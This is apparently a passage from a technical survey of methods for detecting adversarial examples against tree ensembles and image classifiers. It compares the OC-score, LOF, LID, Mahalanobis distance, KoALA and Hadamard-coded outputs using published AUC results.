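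## Tests on tree ensembles, where outputs are compared with a reference set directly

Researchers have to measure whether real attacks make a model respond unusually, because they cannot settle the question from theory. Tree ensembles are convenient to test first because their response to an input is a short list of whole numbers. A detector can compare two such lists position by position, without choosing a network layer or estimating a covariance matrix.

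### More configurations than training examples

An input's output configuration is the list of leaves it reaches, one in each tree of the ensemble. A random forest trains its trees independently on random samples of the data. A boosted ensemble, such as one built with the XGBoost software, trains its trees one after another, each to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

Some combinations of leaves are impossible. Suppose the first of two trees splits a feature at 3, giving two leaves, and the second splits the same feature at 4 and 8, giving three. Two of the 2 × 3 = 6 combinations are impossible because no input can be both below 3 and above 4. The other four correspond to the four intervals into which the splits at 3, 4 and 8 divide the feature. With several features, each possible configuration corresponds to a box in the space of inputs, and the model gives the same output everywhere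 inside a box.

Even so, the number of possible configurations grows fast. Devos, Perini and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, counted them for small XGBoost ensembles trained on the California housing data, which has eight features and 20,600 examples. When each tree was at most five tests deep, an ensemble of six trees had 62,248 possible configurations, one of seven had 173,826 and one of eight had 385,214. Even if every example had a different configuration, about 95% of the eight-tree ensemble's configurations would never occur in the data. The ensemble they later attacked had 100 trees.

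They hypothesize that adversarial examples exploit these unused configurations, through a small, well-chosen change that leaves an input close to familiar ones but sends it to a configuration far from any that occurred in training. The count makes this possible but doesn't show that it happens. With 100 trees, many normal inputs will also reach a configuration that no training example had, so a detector can't rely on novelty alone and has to measure how far a configuration is from the known ones.

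### The OC-score

The score that Devos and colleagues propose, the OC-score, uses the Hamming distance h, which is the number of positions in which two lists differ. Let OC(x) be the configuration of a new input x, and let R be the set of configurations of correctly classified training examples whose label is the one the model has just predicted for x. Then

OC-score(x) = min h(OC(x), o′) over all o′ in R

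This is the nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1. Unlike LOF, it makes no allowance for how crowded the neighbourhood is.

Take an ensemble of five trees and a reference set with two rows for the predicted class, (1,2,1,3,2) and (1,2,2,3,2).

| Input | Configuration | Differences from first row | Differences from second row | OC-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (1,2,1,3,4) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manipulated | (4,2,3,1,2) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

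A threshold of 2 would flag the manipulated input and accept the normal one. The leaf numbers are only labels, so leaf 4 is no further from leaf 1 than leaf 2 is. Every tree also counts equally, even if the leaves being compared hold almost the same value.

Attacks should produce high scores because most leaves favour one class. A correctly classified input mostly reaches leaves that favour its own class. To change the label, an attacker has to replace enough of those leaves with ones that favour the other class, and the mixture may not resemble the usual lists of leaves for either class.

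In the 2022 preprint of this work, Devos and colleagues checked part of that reasoning. They took 100 correctly classified test inputs and made two changed versions of each, one adversarial and one random. The random change affected the same number of features as the adversarial one and had the same maximum size. Overall, the adversarial changes altered many more leaves. The difference was smaller on data with few features, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use. These results show that attacks move inputs a long way in the space of configurations, as the hypothesis requires. But the test compared each changed input with its own original, not with the reference set, so an attack could still land next to a stored configuration of the wrong class.

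Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that adversarial examples usually alter a consistent and fairly small set of features, and used this to construct them faster. When inputs have many features, changing a few barely affects the distance between raw inputs, but it can change which leaf an input reaches in every tree that tests one of the changed features.

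### What the theorem assumes

Devos and colleagues also prove that the expected OC-score is higher for inputs with unlikely configurations than for other inputs. They call a configuration unlikely if the probability that a normal input falls into its box is below some small ε.

One assumption is the technical one that no two splits in the ensemble are identical. The other is that the unlikely configurations are also "unusual", meaning that few normal inputs fall near them either. For any number of leaves w, a normal input must be no more likely to fall within w leaves of an unusual configuration than within w leaves of an ordinary one.

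The conclusion follows from that second assumption. Ignoring the separation by class, let P(w) be the probability that a random normal input has a configuration within w leaves of the new one. With n stored examples, the OC-score exceeds w only if all n are more than w leaves away, which has probability (1 − P(w))ⁿ. With 1,000 stored examples, that probability is about 0.00004 if P(w) is 1%, and about 0.90 if P(w) is 0.01%. The expected score is the sum of (1 − P(w))ⁿ over w, so it is higher when normal inputs are less likely to have configurations near the new one.

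The theorem assumes that adversarial examples use unusual configurations, which is the claim a sceptic would question. Its formal statement doesn't mention attacks. The inputs with unlikely configurations are rare normal inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the rest, so the result applies to attacks only if attacks resemble them. An attack that flips the label by replacing one or two leaves could have a configuration that is rare but differs only slightly from common ones. The theorem also compares only averages, and two groups can have different average scores while overlapping heavily. The case for the OC-score therefore depends on experiments.

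### The main experiment

Devos and colleagues used eight data sets, each with two classes. Two contain images (handwritten 2s and 4s, and two kinds of clothing), and the others include data on house prices, electricity, forest cover and web spam. The data sets have between 8 and 784 features. On each one they trained an XGBoost ensemble, a random forest and a GROOT ensemble, which is a variant of the random forest that chooses its splits to make attacks harder.

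Each data set was divided into five parts. The tree ensembles were trained on four parts and inputs from the fifth were attacked, with each part held out in turn. Each test used 2,000 adversarial examples, 500 from each of four attack methods, and 2,000 unmodified inputs.

The LT-attack and the Kantchelian attack search for the smallest change that flips the label. The Veritas attack limits how far any feature may move and searches for the most confident wrong answer within that limit. These three have full access to the trees. The Cube attack has access only to the model's predictions. It makes random changes and keeps those that push the prediction towards the wrong label.

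The OC-score had four rivals. Model uncertainty, which Devos and colleagues call ambiguity, is the simplest. If p is the model's probability for one of the two classes, the score is

uncertainty(x) = 1 − |2p − 1|

This value is 1 when the model is undecided and 0 when it is certain. The two general anomaly detectors, LOF and an isolation forest, were trained on the data themselves. The last baseline, ML-LOO, comes from research on neural networks. It sets each feature to zero in turn, records how much the predicted probability changes, and uses the spread of those changes as the score.

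For XGBoost, the ROC AUC over all four attacks was as follows.

| Data set | Features | OC-score | Model uncertainty | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| electricity | 8 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| covtype (forest cover) | 54 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| higgs | 33 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| mnist2v4 (digits) | 784 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
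| fmnist2v4 (clothing) | 784 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| webspam | 254 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

The OC-score performed best on every data set. LOF ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 and the isolation forest from 0.50 to 0.62, so neither was much better than guessing on most of the data. On random forests, the OC-score ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 and LOF from 0.59 to 0.81.

ML-LOO was erratic. On GROOT ensembles it reached 0.86 for the digits but only 0.04 for ijcnn1, where it gave nearly every manipulated input a more normal score than the unmodified inputs. Reversing the score would have given 0.96 on ijcnn1, but a defender without examples of attacks couldn't have known whether to reverse it.

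### Confident and hesitant mistakes

The averages combine kinds of attack with very different results. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops as soon as the label flips, so the model's wrong answer has a probability only just above one half. The Veritas and Cube attacks tend to make the model give wrong answers with high confidence. The table gives the mean AUC over the eight data sets for each kind.

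| Ensemble | Attacks | OC-score | Model uncertainty | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | low confidence | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost | high confidence | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | low confidence | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | high confidence | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GROOT | low confidence | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GROOT | high confidence | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Model uncertainty detects low-confidence attacks better than the OC-score does on all three kinds of ensemble, and it requires no reference set. XGBoost is very confident about most normal inputs, so a low-confidence prediction stands out. But an attacker can evade this check without knowing anything about the detector, by aiming for inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

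In a more extreme case from the 2022 preprint, Devos and colleagues used only Veritas but varied how large a change it could make. On phoneme, a small data set with five features, the mean uncertainty was 0.017 for normal inputs and 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples. When Veritas could make changes five times the median size of the changes in the closest examples, the mean for adversarial examples fell to 0.008. The model was then about 99.6% confident on average in its wrong answers, compared with 99.2% in its answers on normal inputs, and the AUC of model uncertainty dropped below 0.5.

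In the 2023 study, Devos and colleagues also sorted all the XGBoost test inputs by the model's confidence and measured how accurately each detector separated attacks from normal inputs at each level. Uncertainty did better than the OC-score only where confidence was lowest. Its accuracy fell steeply toward the middle of the range, because normal and manipulated inputs have similar confidence there. The OC-score stayed accurate throughout. Each detector flagged every input that scored above its median, which is sensible in this test because exactly half the inputs were attacks. An operator wouldn't know the proportion of attacks, and the preprint lists the difficulty of choosing a threshold among the method's limitations.

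### Why LOF improves on larger changes

The positions of the manipulated inputs can explain LOF's results. Each attack starts from a normal test input. If it moves that input only slightly, the nearest training examples and the distances to them barely change, so the input's LOF stays close to its original value. When the scores of a group of inputs barely change, the AUC is near 0.5, as it was for LOF against low-confidence attacks on XGBoost.

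LOF works better when an attack has to change the input more. In the preprint, Devos and colleagues measured the smallest change that flips a label, with features scaled from 0 to 1. For covtype, the median was 0.014 with XGBoost, 0.08 with a random forest and 0.5 with GROOT. A change of 0.5 is half a feature's range and can easily put an input where there are no training data. LOF also did well in the preprint on three data sets with few features (phoneme, covtype and ijcnn1) when the attack could make its largest changes.

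The 2023 results show the same pattern. On covtype, LOF's AUC rose from 0.65 with XGBoost to 0.84 with GROOT, compared with 0.85 for the OC-score with GROOT. Devos and colleagues also report that LOF did reasonably well against the Cube attack on four data sets. They suggest this crude attack produces inputs closer to ordinary outliers than to truly deceptive examples.

Hardening a model can therefore make attacks on it easier to detect, since they have to be larger. But it can also make the model less accurate on normal inputs. In the preprint's tests, the GROOT ensemble classified 69% of normal covtype inputs correctly, compared with 89% for XGBoost.

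A score based on leaves can fail when changes are large. As in an isolation forest, two inputs that lie beyond the range of the training data on the same side in every feature reach the same leaf in every tree, however far out they are. If some training examples at the edge of the range also reach those leaves, an extreme input can have an OC-score of zero, while LOF on the raw inputs would flag it.

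Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, use this property as a detector. They compute the average Hamming distance between each test input's leaves and those of the other test inputs, and treat a *low* value as the sign of out-of-distribution data. On tabular data they report AUCs of at least 0.97. They also state a theorem that test inputs always share all their leaves if the region they span doesn't overlap the region spanned by the training data. This holds for inputs beyond the training range on the same side in every feature, but not in general. For example, if the training data fill a square from 0 to 1 in both features, the points (0.2, 5) and (0.8, 5) lie well outside it, but a tree that splits the first feature at 0.5 still puts them in different leaves.

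With the detector of Shen and colleagues, the result for an input also depends on the other inputs around it. A single strange input among normal ones would share few leaves with them and so look normal. The OC-score doesn't have this problem because it compares each input with a fixed reference set.

### What the comparison with LOF can show

In the main experiment, Devos and colleagues ran LOF on the raw inputs and the OC-score on the leaves. The two methods differed in both what they measured and how they measured it, so the results don't show that Hamming distance is a better anomaly score than LOF. LOF on raw inputs ignores the model, so it would give an input the same score whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

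The OC-score had other advantages over LOF in this comparison. It compared each input only with training examples of the predicted class, while LOF used a single model for all the data. LOF also used scikit-learn's default settings, and on the four largest data sets it was fitted to a random sample of at most 20,000 training examples, because fitting it to all of them took hours.

Running LOF on the lists of leaves and plain nearest-neighbour distance on the raw inputs would separate these effects. Without those tests, the most likely explanation for most of the gap is the representation, since small changes to the input are hard to detect in the raw features. Later work by Braun, Cohen and Rokach (2025), *Adversarial evasion attacks detection for tree-based ensembles*, gives this some support. They also re-encode inputs using the tree structure, and report that detectors trained on the new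 encoding catch more attacks than those trained on the original features.

A more serious limit is that no attack in the experiment took the OC-score into account. All four aimed only to change the model's answer, either with the smallest change to the input or with the most confidence in the wrong answer. An attacker who knows the trees and has similar training data could also search for a wrong answer whose leaves match a stored list. The results don't show how often such a search would succeed, and the preprint acknowledges that the method may inspire new kinds of attack.

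### How large the reference set has to be

The OC-score compares each new input with every stored example of the predicted class, so a smaller reference set saves time. To test how much of the set they could discard, Devos and colleagues drew random samples from the correctly classified training examples and kept the ensembles the same.

Using only 10% of the reference examples lowered the AUC for XGBoost slightly at most. On covtype, this reduced the stored configurations from about 417,000 to 41,700 and scoring time by 97%. Scoring time probably fell by more than the 90% cut in the set's size because the smaller table fits better in the processor's fast cache. On ijcnn1, scoring time fell in proportion to the size of the set. The smallest set in this test, for the pictures of clothing, had 1,050 examples.

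The scores can change even when the AUC is stable. Removing stored examples can only increase an input's distance to the nearest one, so every score rises or stays the same. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can remain stable if the scores of normal and manipulated inputs rise together. But a threshold chosen with the full reference set would produce more false alarms with the reduced one, so the operator has to choose a new threshold. Random sampling could also remove most examples of a rare but legitimate kind of input, and an average over all normal inputs would hardly reveal the harm.

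### A test by other researchers

In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024) tested the OC-score on models that detect intrusions in computer networks and cars. They used the published code and the entire reference set, but got much less consistent results.

| Data set | Ensemble | Largest change per feature | AUC of the OC-score |
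|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | XGBoost, 50 trees | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | XGBoost, 25 trees | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| HCRL-Survival-Analysis | random forest, 50 trees | 0.00015 | 1.00 |
| CIC-IoV-2024 | random forest, 25 trees | 0.005 | 0.38 |

The OC-score did no better than guessing on two of the four data sets, and worse than guessing on one of those two. The test was published with a rival detector, Iceman, which scored at least 0.98 on all four. Iceman has an advantage in such a test because it searches in advance for regions where a change of limited size flips the label, and that search uses one of the two tools that produced the attacks. This may explain why Iceman did so well, but it doesn't explain why the OC-score failed.

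Neither the small ensembles nor the tiny changes are enough to explain the result, since the OC-score succeeded on another ensemble of 25 trees and also against changes of at most 0.00015. Many inputs may already have been close to the decision boundary, which Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani found was more common among intrusions than among harmless traffic in CIC-IoV-2024. Changing such an input's label may take only a few different leaves, so its configuration would stay close to stored ones, a case that the theorem's second assumption excludes. They did not test this explanation for the OC-score.

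The same researchers later obtained the opposite result on CIC-IoV-2024. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025), they used a random forest of 254 trees, and the OC-score reached an AUC of 1.000 in all five repetitions. The larger ensemble may have helped, because it gives the score more positions where outputs can differ. But the researchers also changed the attacks, constructing them against a substitute model trained on other data instead of against the forest itself. Such attacks may overshoot the forest's real decision boundary, which would make them easier to detect. Because both changes were made at once, the two studies can't show which one improved the result. The later paper nevertheless adopts the hypothesis of Devos and colleagues as an established lemma and builds Maverick, a faster detector for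 cars, on it.

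## Tests on image classifiers with fixed attacks

A detector can measure more in a neural image classifier than in a tree ensemble. It can use the class probabilities, the logits they are computed from, or the features at any earlier layer, including the input image. Most of the tests use small images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and SVHN (house numbers).

Most of the attacks derive from FGSM, a one-step method by Goodfellow and colleagues. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller FGSM steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small change that produces a wrong answer, and has a setting for how confident that answer should be. All of these are fixed attacks, designed to fool the classifier without taking the detector into account.

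### Why the highest probability is a poor guide

The simplest detector flags an input if its highest class probability is low. It needs no reference set, and it works when an attack stops just past the decision boundary. It fails on confident errors, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the logits of a two-class network differ by 5, the higher probability is 0.993. If an attacker pushes the features further in the same direction until the logits differ by 10, that probability rises to 0.99995, even if the features are now far from any in the training data.

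Papernot and McDaniel (2018) point out in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that networks tend to give the wrong class of an adversarial example more probability than they gave the right class of the original. In such cases, a detector based on the highest probability would rate the adversarial example as more normal than the original. Model uncertainty showed the same weakness on tree ensembles.

### Logits under random noise

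A detector can get more out of the logits by checking how they react when the image changes a little. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise η to the input and measure how far each other class z gains on the predicted class y:

g(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

Here f_y and f_z are the logits. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the method subtracts the average gain for that pair on clean training images and divides by the gain's standard deviation. It then averages the result over many noise samples and flags the image if the average for any class z exceeds the threshold for the pair (y, z).

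Suppose the logit for "gibbon" exceeds the logit for "panda" by 6 on a doctored picture, but by only 2 once noise is added, so panda gains 4 relative to gibbon. If the average gain on real gibbon pictures is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, the standardised score is 3.5, which is high enough to look suspicious. The score also suggests that the picture originally showed a panda.

The method relies on the idea that an attack fits its change very closely to one image, and that noise partly undoes it. Roth and colleagues found that, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, an adversarial image was only about 7.5% as far from its original as from the nearest other image, so noise is more likely to move it back towards the original class than towards a third one. Adversarial images were also slightly further from the decision boundary on average than natural images were (0.37 against 0.27),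 so closeness to the boundary does not explain the effect of noise. Because noise alone generally did not restore the right label, the method measures the direction of the change that noise causes and not just the new label.

The test caught 99.1% of PGD attacks on the largest CIFAR-10 network, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. On ImageNet, it caught at least 99.6% of attacks on all five networks, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. CW attacks were harder to detect. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the test caught 91.6% of them, with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

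These figures come from fixed attacks. Roth and colleagues also tested an attack that took the noise into account, and detection on the largest network fell to 71.4% while false positives rose to 4.5%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later attributed the whole approach to the misconception that quirks of the standard attacks can be used to identify all adversarial examples.

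### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, moved one step further inward. They estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class surround a new image in the last hidden layer:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of that class, and φ gives the hidden features. A low value is suspicious. Each image adds to the sum, but nearer ones add far more. With the bandwidth σ set to 1, an image at distance 1 adds 0.37 and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001.

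Feinman and colleagues expected an attack to move a digit towards the wrong class without quite reaching it. To test this, they followed BIM step by step on a few digits. The density under the true class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. If an altered digit gets very close to the wrong class, a detector can no longer identify it by its density.

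For those cases, Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. They ran each image through the network 50 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units, and used the variance of the answers as a second score. They combined the two scores with a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The combined detector's AUC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. The normal examples included images with random noise, so the detector could not succeed just by noticing that an image had changed.

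The two scores gave very different results for one version of BIM, which continues for a fixed number of steps after the label has flipped. On CIFAR-10, 98.8% of its images had a lower density than their originals, but only 4.0% had a higher uncertainty. The attack had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the network's uncertainty was lower for them than for ordinary photographs.

Later in 2017, according to Roth and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner fooled the dropout measure on CIFAR-10 in 98% of attempts.

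### Local dimension

Density ignores how the neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a normal point and an adversarial one that each have 50 neighbours within a fixed radius, the same average distance to those neighbours and the same kernel density. But the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

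Ma and colleagues estimate LID, the rate at which the number of neighbours grows with distance, from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / r_k) over i = 1, …, k)

With k = 4, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, although the fourth neighbour is equally far away in both cases. The estimate is high when the distances are nearly equal, which happens when a point lies slightly off the surface on which the normal data lie. Ma and colleagues expect attacks to produce such points, because most attacks can change every pixel and so can move an image off that surface in any direction. The altered image's neighbours may then belong to several classes.

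Their detector computes LID in every layer, using random batches of 100 normal images as the reference set, and feeds the values into a logistic regression. The AUCs on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Density and dropout uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| BIM, stopping at the boundary | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 0.889 | 0.959 |
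| CW | 0.938 | 0.989 |

LID did better against every attack, both here and on MNIST and SVHN. But such figures depend a lot on the set-up. When another group tested LID against CW on CIFAR-10 later that year with different networks, its AUC was only 0.80 to 0.82.

### Distance to the nearest class centre

That other group was Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their own score is a Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

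M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of hidden features, and μ_c is the average list for class c. M is the negative of the squared distance, so a low value is suspicious. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, so every training image helps to estimate it, which eases the shortage of data that Szyc and colleagues described.

Sharing the matrix Σ across classes also has a theoretical basis. Suppose the features of each class follow a normal distribution with its own centre and a common Σ. The log-density of class c then contains the term −½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f, which is the same for every class, plus terms that are linear in f. The common term cancels in the softmax, leaving linear terms of the same form as an ordinary network's logits. An ordinary classifier is therefore compatible with features that form such clusters, though this doesn't prove that they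 do. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest centre was about as accurate as using the network's own output, which gives the assumption some support.

The common term helps to measure how far the features lie from all the classes together. Class probabilities lack this information because the term cancels in the softmax, but Mahalanobis distance keeps it.

The full detector first changes the image slightly in the direction that improves its score, which helps normal images more than abnormal ones. It then combines the distances from several layers. One test used house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. Scoring by the highest probability caught 32% of the house numbers, using Mahalanobis distance in the last feature layer caught 55%, and the full detector caught 96%.

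On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the full detector had an AUC of 0.999 for FGSM, 0.996 for BIM, 0.916 for DeepFool (which searches for the shortest path across the decision boundary) and 0.958 for CW, compared with 0.822 for LID on CW. These attacks were all fixed, and Tramèr's reduction later cast doubt on treating the results as worst-case performance.

### Labels of the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors method finds the training images closest to a new one in each layer and counts how many have a label other than the predicted one. That count is the input's nonconformity. The prediction's credibility is the share of held-out trusted images with a count at least as high.

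Suppose a three-layer network labels a doctored image of a panda "gibbon", and the method looks at five neighbours in each layer. All five might be pandas in the first layer, four in the second, and only one in the last, with the rest gibbons. The nonconformity, which counts the neighbours that don't match the network's label, is then 10 out of 15. If 2% of the held-out images have a count of 10 or more, the credibility is 0.02. The count rises when the neighbours' class changes between early and late layers. A person can also look at the neighbours to see why an answer has low credibility.

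The count ignores distance, so an input that is far from everything can still get full credibility if its nearest neighbours agree with the prediction. In tests on out-of-distribution inputs, which were rotated images and classes absent from training, average credibility still stayed below 10%, while the network's own probabilities indicated a confidence of 20% to 50%. Papernot and McDaniel also report low credibility for adversarial examples from the attacks available at the time.

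### Testing a whole batch

At the far end from the output is the image itself. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, ignored the model and asked whether a batch of inputs could have come from the same distribution as the training data. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which looks for the function f whose average differs most between two samples:

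MMD = max over f of (average of f on the first sample − average of f on the second)

The function has to come from a limited family, because an unrestricted function could separate any two samples perfectly. The test uses 10,000 random resamplings to estimate how large the discrepancy would be by chance, and raises an alarm if a value as large as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time.

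Grosse and colleagues called an attack confidently detected if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. For most combinations of data and attack, this took a batch of 50 manipulated inputs. Ten were enough for an attack on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, but JSMA on MNIST required 100. A decision-tree attack that changed about one pixel per digit went undetected even in batches of 500.

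The test can show that an attack is under way, but not which inputs are manipulated. It also loses power as the number of manipulated inputs in a batch falls, so an attacker could avoid detection by sending a few among many ordinary ones. Because the test doesn't use the model, it responds to any change in the data. On MNIST, the discrepancy was 0.105 for untouched digits and 0.603 for a strong FGSM attack, but 1.021 for digits that were only blurred.

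In the same study, Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, to find individual manipulated inputs. On MNIST, this class caught over 99% of FGSM attacks and 84% of JSMA attacks. In a footnote, they acknowledge that recent work had found their approach vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, which take more computation.

### KoALA: two measures that should agree

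Later detectors also come with high scores against fixed attacks. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, put no threshold on a score. Their detector turns the last features of an image into a list p of positive numbers that add up to 1, and compares it with a central list c for each class. It does this with two measures:

KL(c, p) = Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ / pᵢ)

L₀(c, p) = number of features i for which |cᵢ − pᵢ| exceeds τ times the average difference

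KL responds to small shifts in many features, and the L₀ count is meant for large shifts in a few. KoALA finds the closest class under each measure and flags the image if the two classes differ.

Suppose class A has the central list (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), class B has (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and a new image gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2). With τ = 0.75, the setting in the main tests, the results are:

| Class | KL | L₀ count |
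|---|---|---|
| A | 0.086 | 4 |
| B | 0.167 | 2 |

A is the closer match by KL, but B is closer by the count, so KoALA flags the image. The example also shows that a list can differ from A very slightly and still get the highest possible count if the differences are even, because the count compares each difference with the average. Li and Shoukry therefore have to fine-tune the network on clean images until the two measures usually agree.

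They prove that an attack of limited size can't move both measures to the same wrong class if, among other conditions, the central lists of the two classes differ enough in at least one feature. In their tests with PGD, the detector made no errors on images that met the conditions. At the smaller attack size, 3,345 CIFAR-10 images met them, but only 510 of 5,000 images did on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder data set on which they used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. On the other CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught only 42% of attacks. An operator can't check the conditions for a live input, because they depend on its true class.

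On all the CIFAR-10 images, the basic version had a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.94 and a recall of 0.81. The headline figures of 0.96 and 0.97 are for an extended version, KoALA+, which adds a code for each class to the features. On Tiny-ImageNet, KoALA+ had a precision of 0.71. If half of the test inputs were attacks, as the figures for the basic version imply, KoALA+ flagged more than a third of the normal images. The abstract gives a recall of 0.94 for this data set, but the detailed results show 0.88 for KoALA+ and 0.94 for a different variant.

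The discrepancy is larger on CIFAR-10. KoALA+ had a recall of 0.97 against PGD, but in a comparison with older detectors at the same attack size, it caught 71% of PGD attacks, 74% of FGSM attacks and 69% of CW attacks. The comparison counts only images that the detector accepted before the attack. That can't explain the gap, because KoALA+ accepted about 96% of clean images. The two figures probably rest on different ways of counting successes. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how many attacks such a detector would catch, and it applies only to standard attacks.

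### Hadamard codes: outputs that can contradict themselves

Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, change the model's output so that it can be inconsistent. They work on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, and object detection, which draws boxes around objects and labels them. Both tasks matter for self-driving cars.

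Their network gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones and predicts each bit separately, whereas an ordinary network has one output per class. In a Hadamard code, any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits. With four bits, the codewords for four classes could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001.

To decode a prediction h of length L, the method replaces each bit b with 2b − 1, takes the dot product with each class's codeword in the same form, and divides by L. The prediction 1010 gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so the second class has probability 1. The prediction 1011 matches no codeword and gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which can't be a set of probabilities because one value is negative. The method then finds the closest valid set, (⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓). The basic anomaly score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, which is 1.0 here.

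Uncertainty alone does not raise this score. A prediction halfway between the first two codewords, (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), decodes to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is valid, so the score is zero. In practice, though, pixels where the network is uncertain tend to have higher scores, even in clean pictures. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore also trained small models, on clean data only, to predict the score from the network's confidence. One of the resulting detectors counts the pixels whose score is above the 85th percentile for comparable clean pixels.

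For segmentation of street scenes, with all attacks, strengths and two kinds of random noise pooled, this version had an AUC of 0.802. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the class probabilities are spread, had 0.716. Most of the difference came from one attack:

| Change to the image | Entropy | Hadamard, 85% version |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| PGD | 0.922 | 0.961 |
| Metzen attack | 0.450 | 0.759 |
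| Gaussian noise | 0.629 | 0.685 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.621 | 0.644 |

The Metzen attack was designed for segmentation, and entropy did worse than random guessing at detecting it. An older method called feature squeezing, which compares the model's answers for an image and for simplified copies of it, did about as well overall (0.807) but needed three times as much computation.

Görnhardt and colleagues also tested where the gain comes from, which few of the older studies did, and found that both parts of the idea contribute. On another segmentation network, scoring by entropy gave an AUC of 0.725. Keeping an ordinary output with one number per class, but allowing those numbers to be inconsistent with each other and scoring the inconsistency, raised this to 0.769. Hadamard codes raised it further to 0.804.

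In object detection, the 85% version had an AUC of only 0.543 because a picture contains few objects to count. A version that measures how far the scores differ from their predicted values did best, at 0.744, compared with 0.612 for the highest probability. Its AUC was at least 0.94 for three of the four attacks, 0.706 for an attack that makes objects vanish, and no better than guessing for random noise. An operator would have to know which version suits the task. The codes also don't protect against an attack that changes all the bits consistently, because a complete codeword for the wrong class has a score of zero.

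### A robust classifier hides the attack

The type of classifier can matter as much as the score. In an exploratory experiment, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, applied Mahalanobis distance to the activations of two image classifiers. It detected adversarial images with an AUC of about 0.8, depending on the layer, on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist attacks. Another method, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the answer, did only slightly better than chance on the robust classifier. The experiment did not include attacks on the detectors themselves.

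This result is the opposite of the one for tree ensembles, where hardening the model made attacks easier for LOF to detect. This may be because attacks on the trees could be as large as necessary, while attacks on images usually have a fixed maximum size. Robust training makes a network less sensitive to changes of that size, so its activations may stay close to normal. If this is right, a defender who hardens the classifier will get less benefit from a detector that uses its features. A small experiment with one robust model is not conclusive, but it is a reason to test a detector on the model it will protect.

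### Training on one attack and facing another

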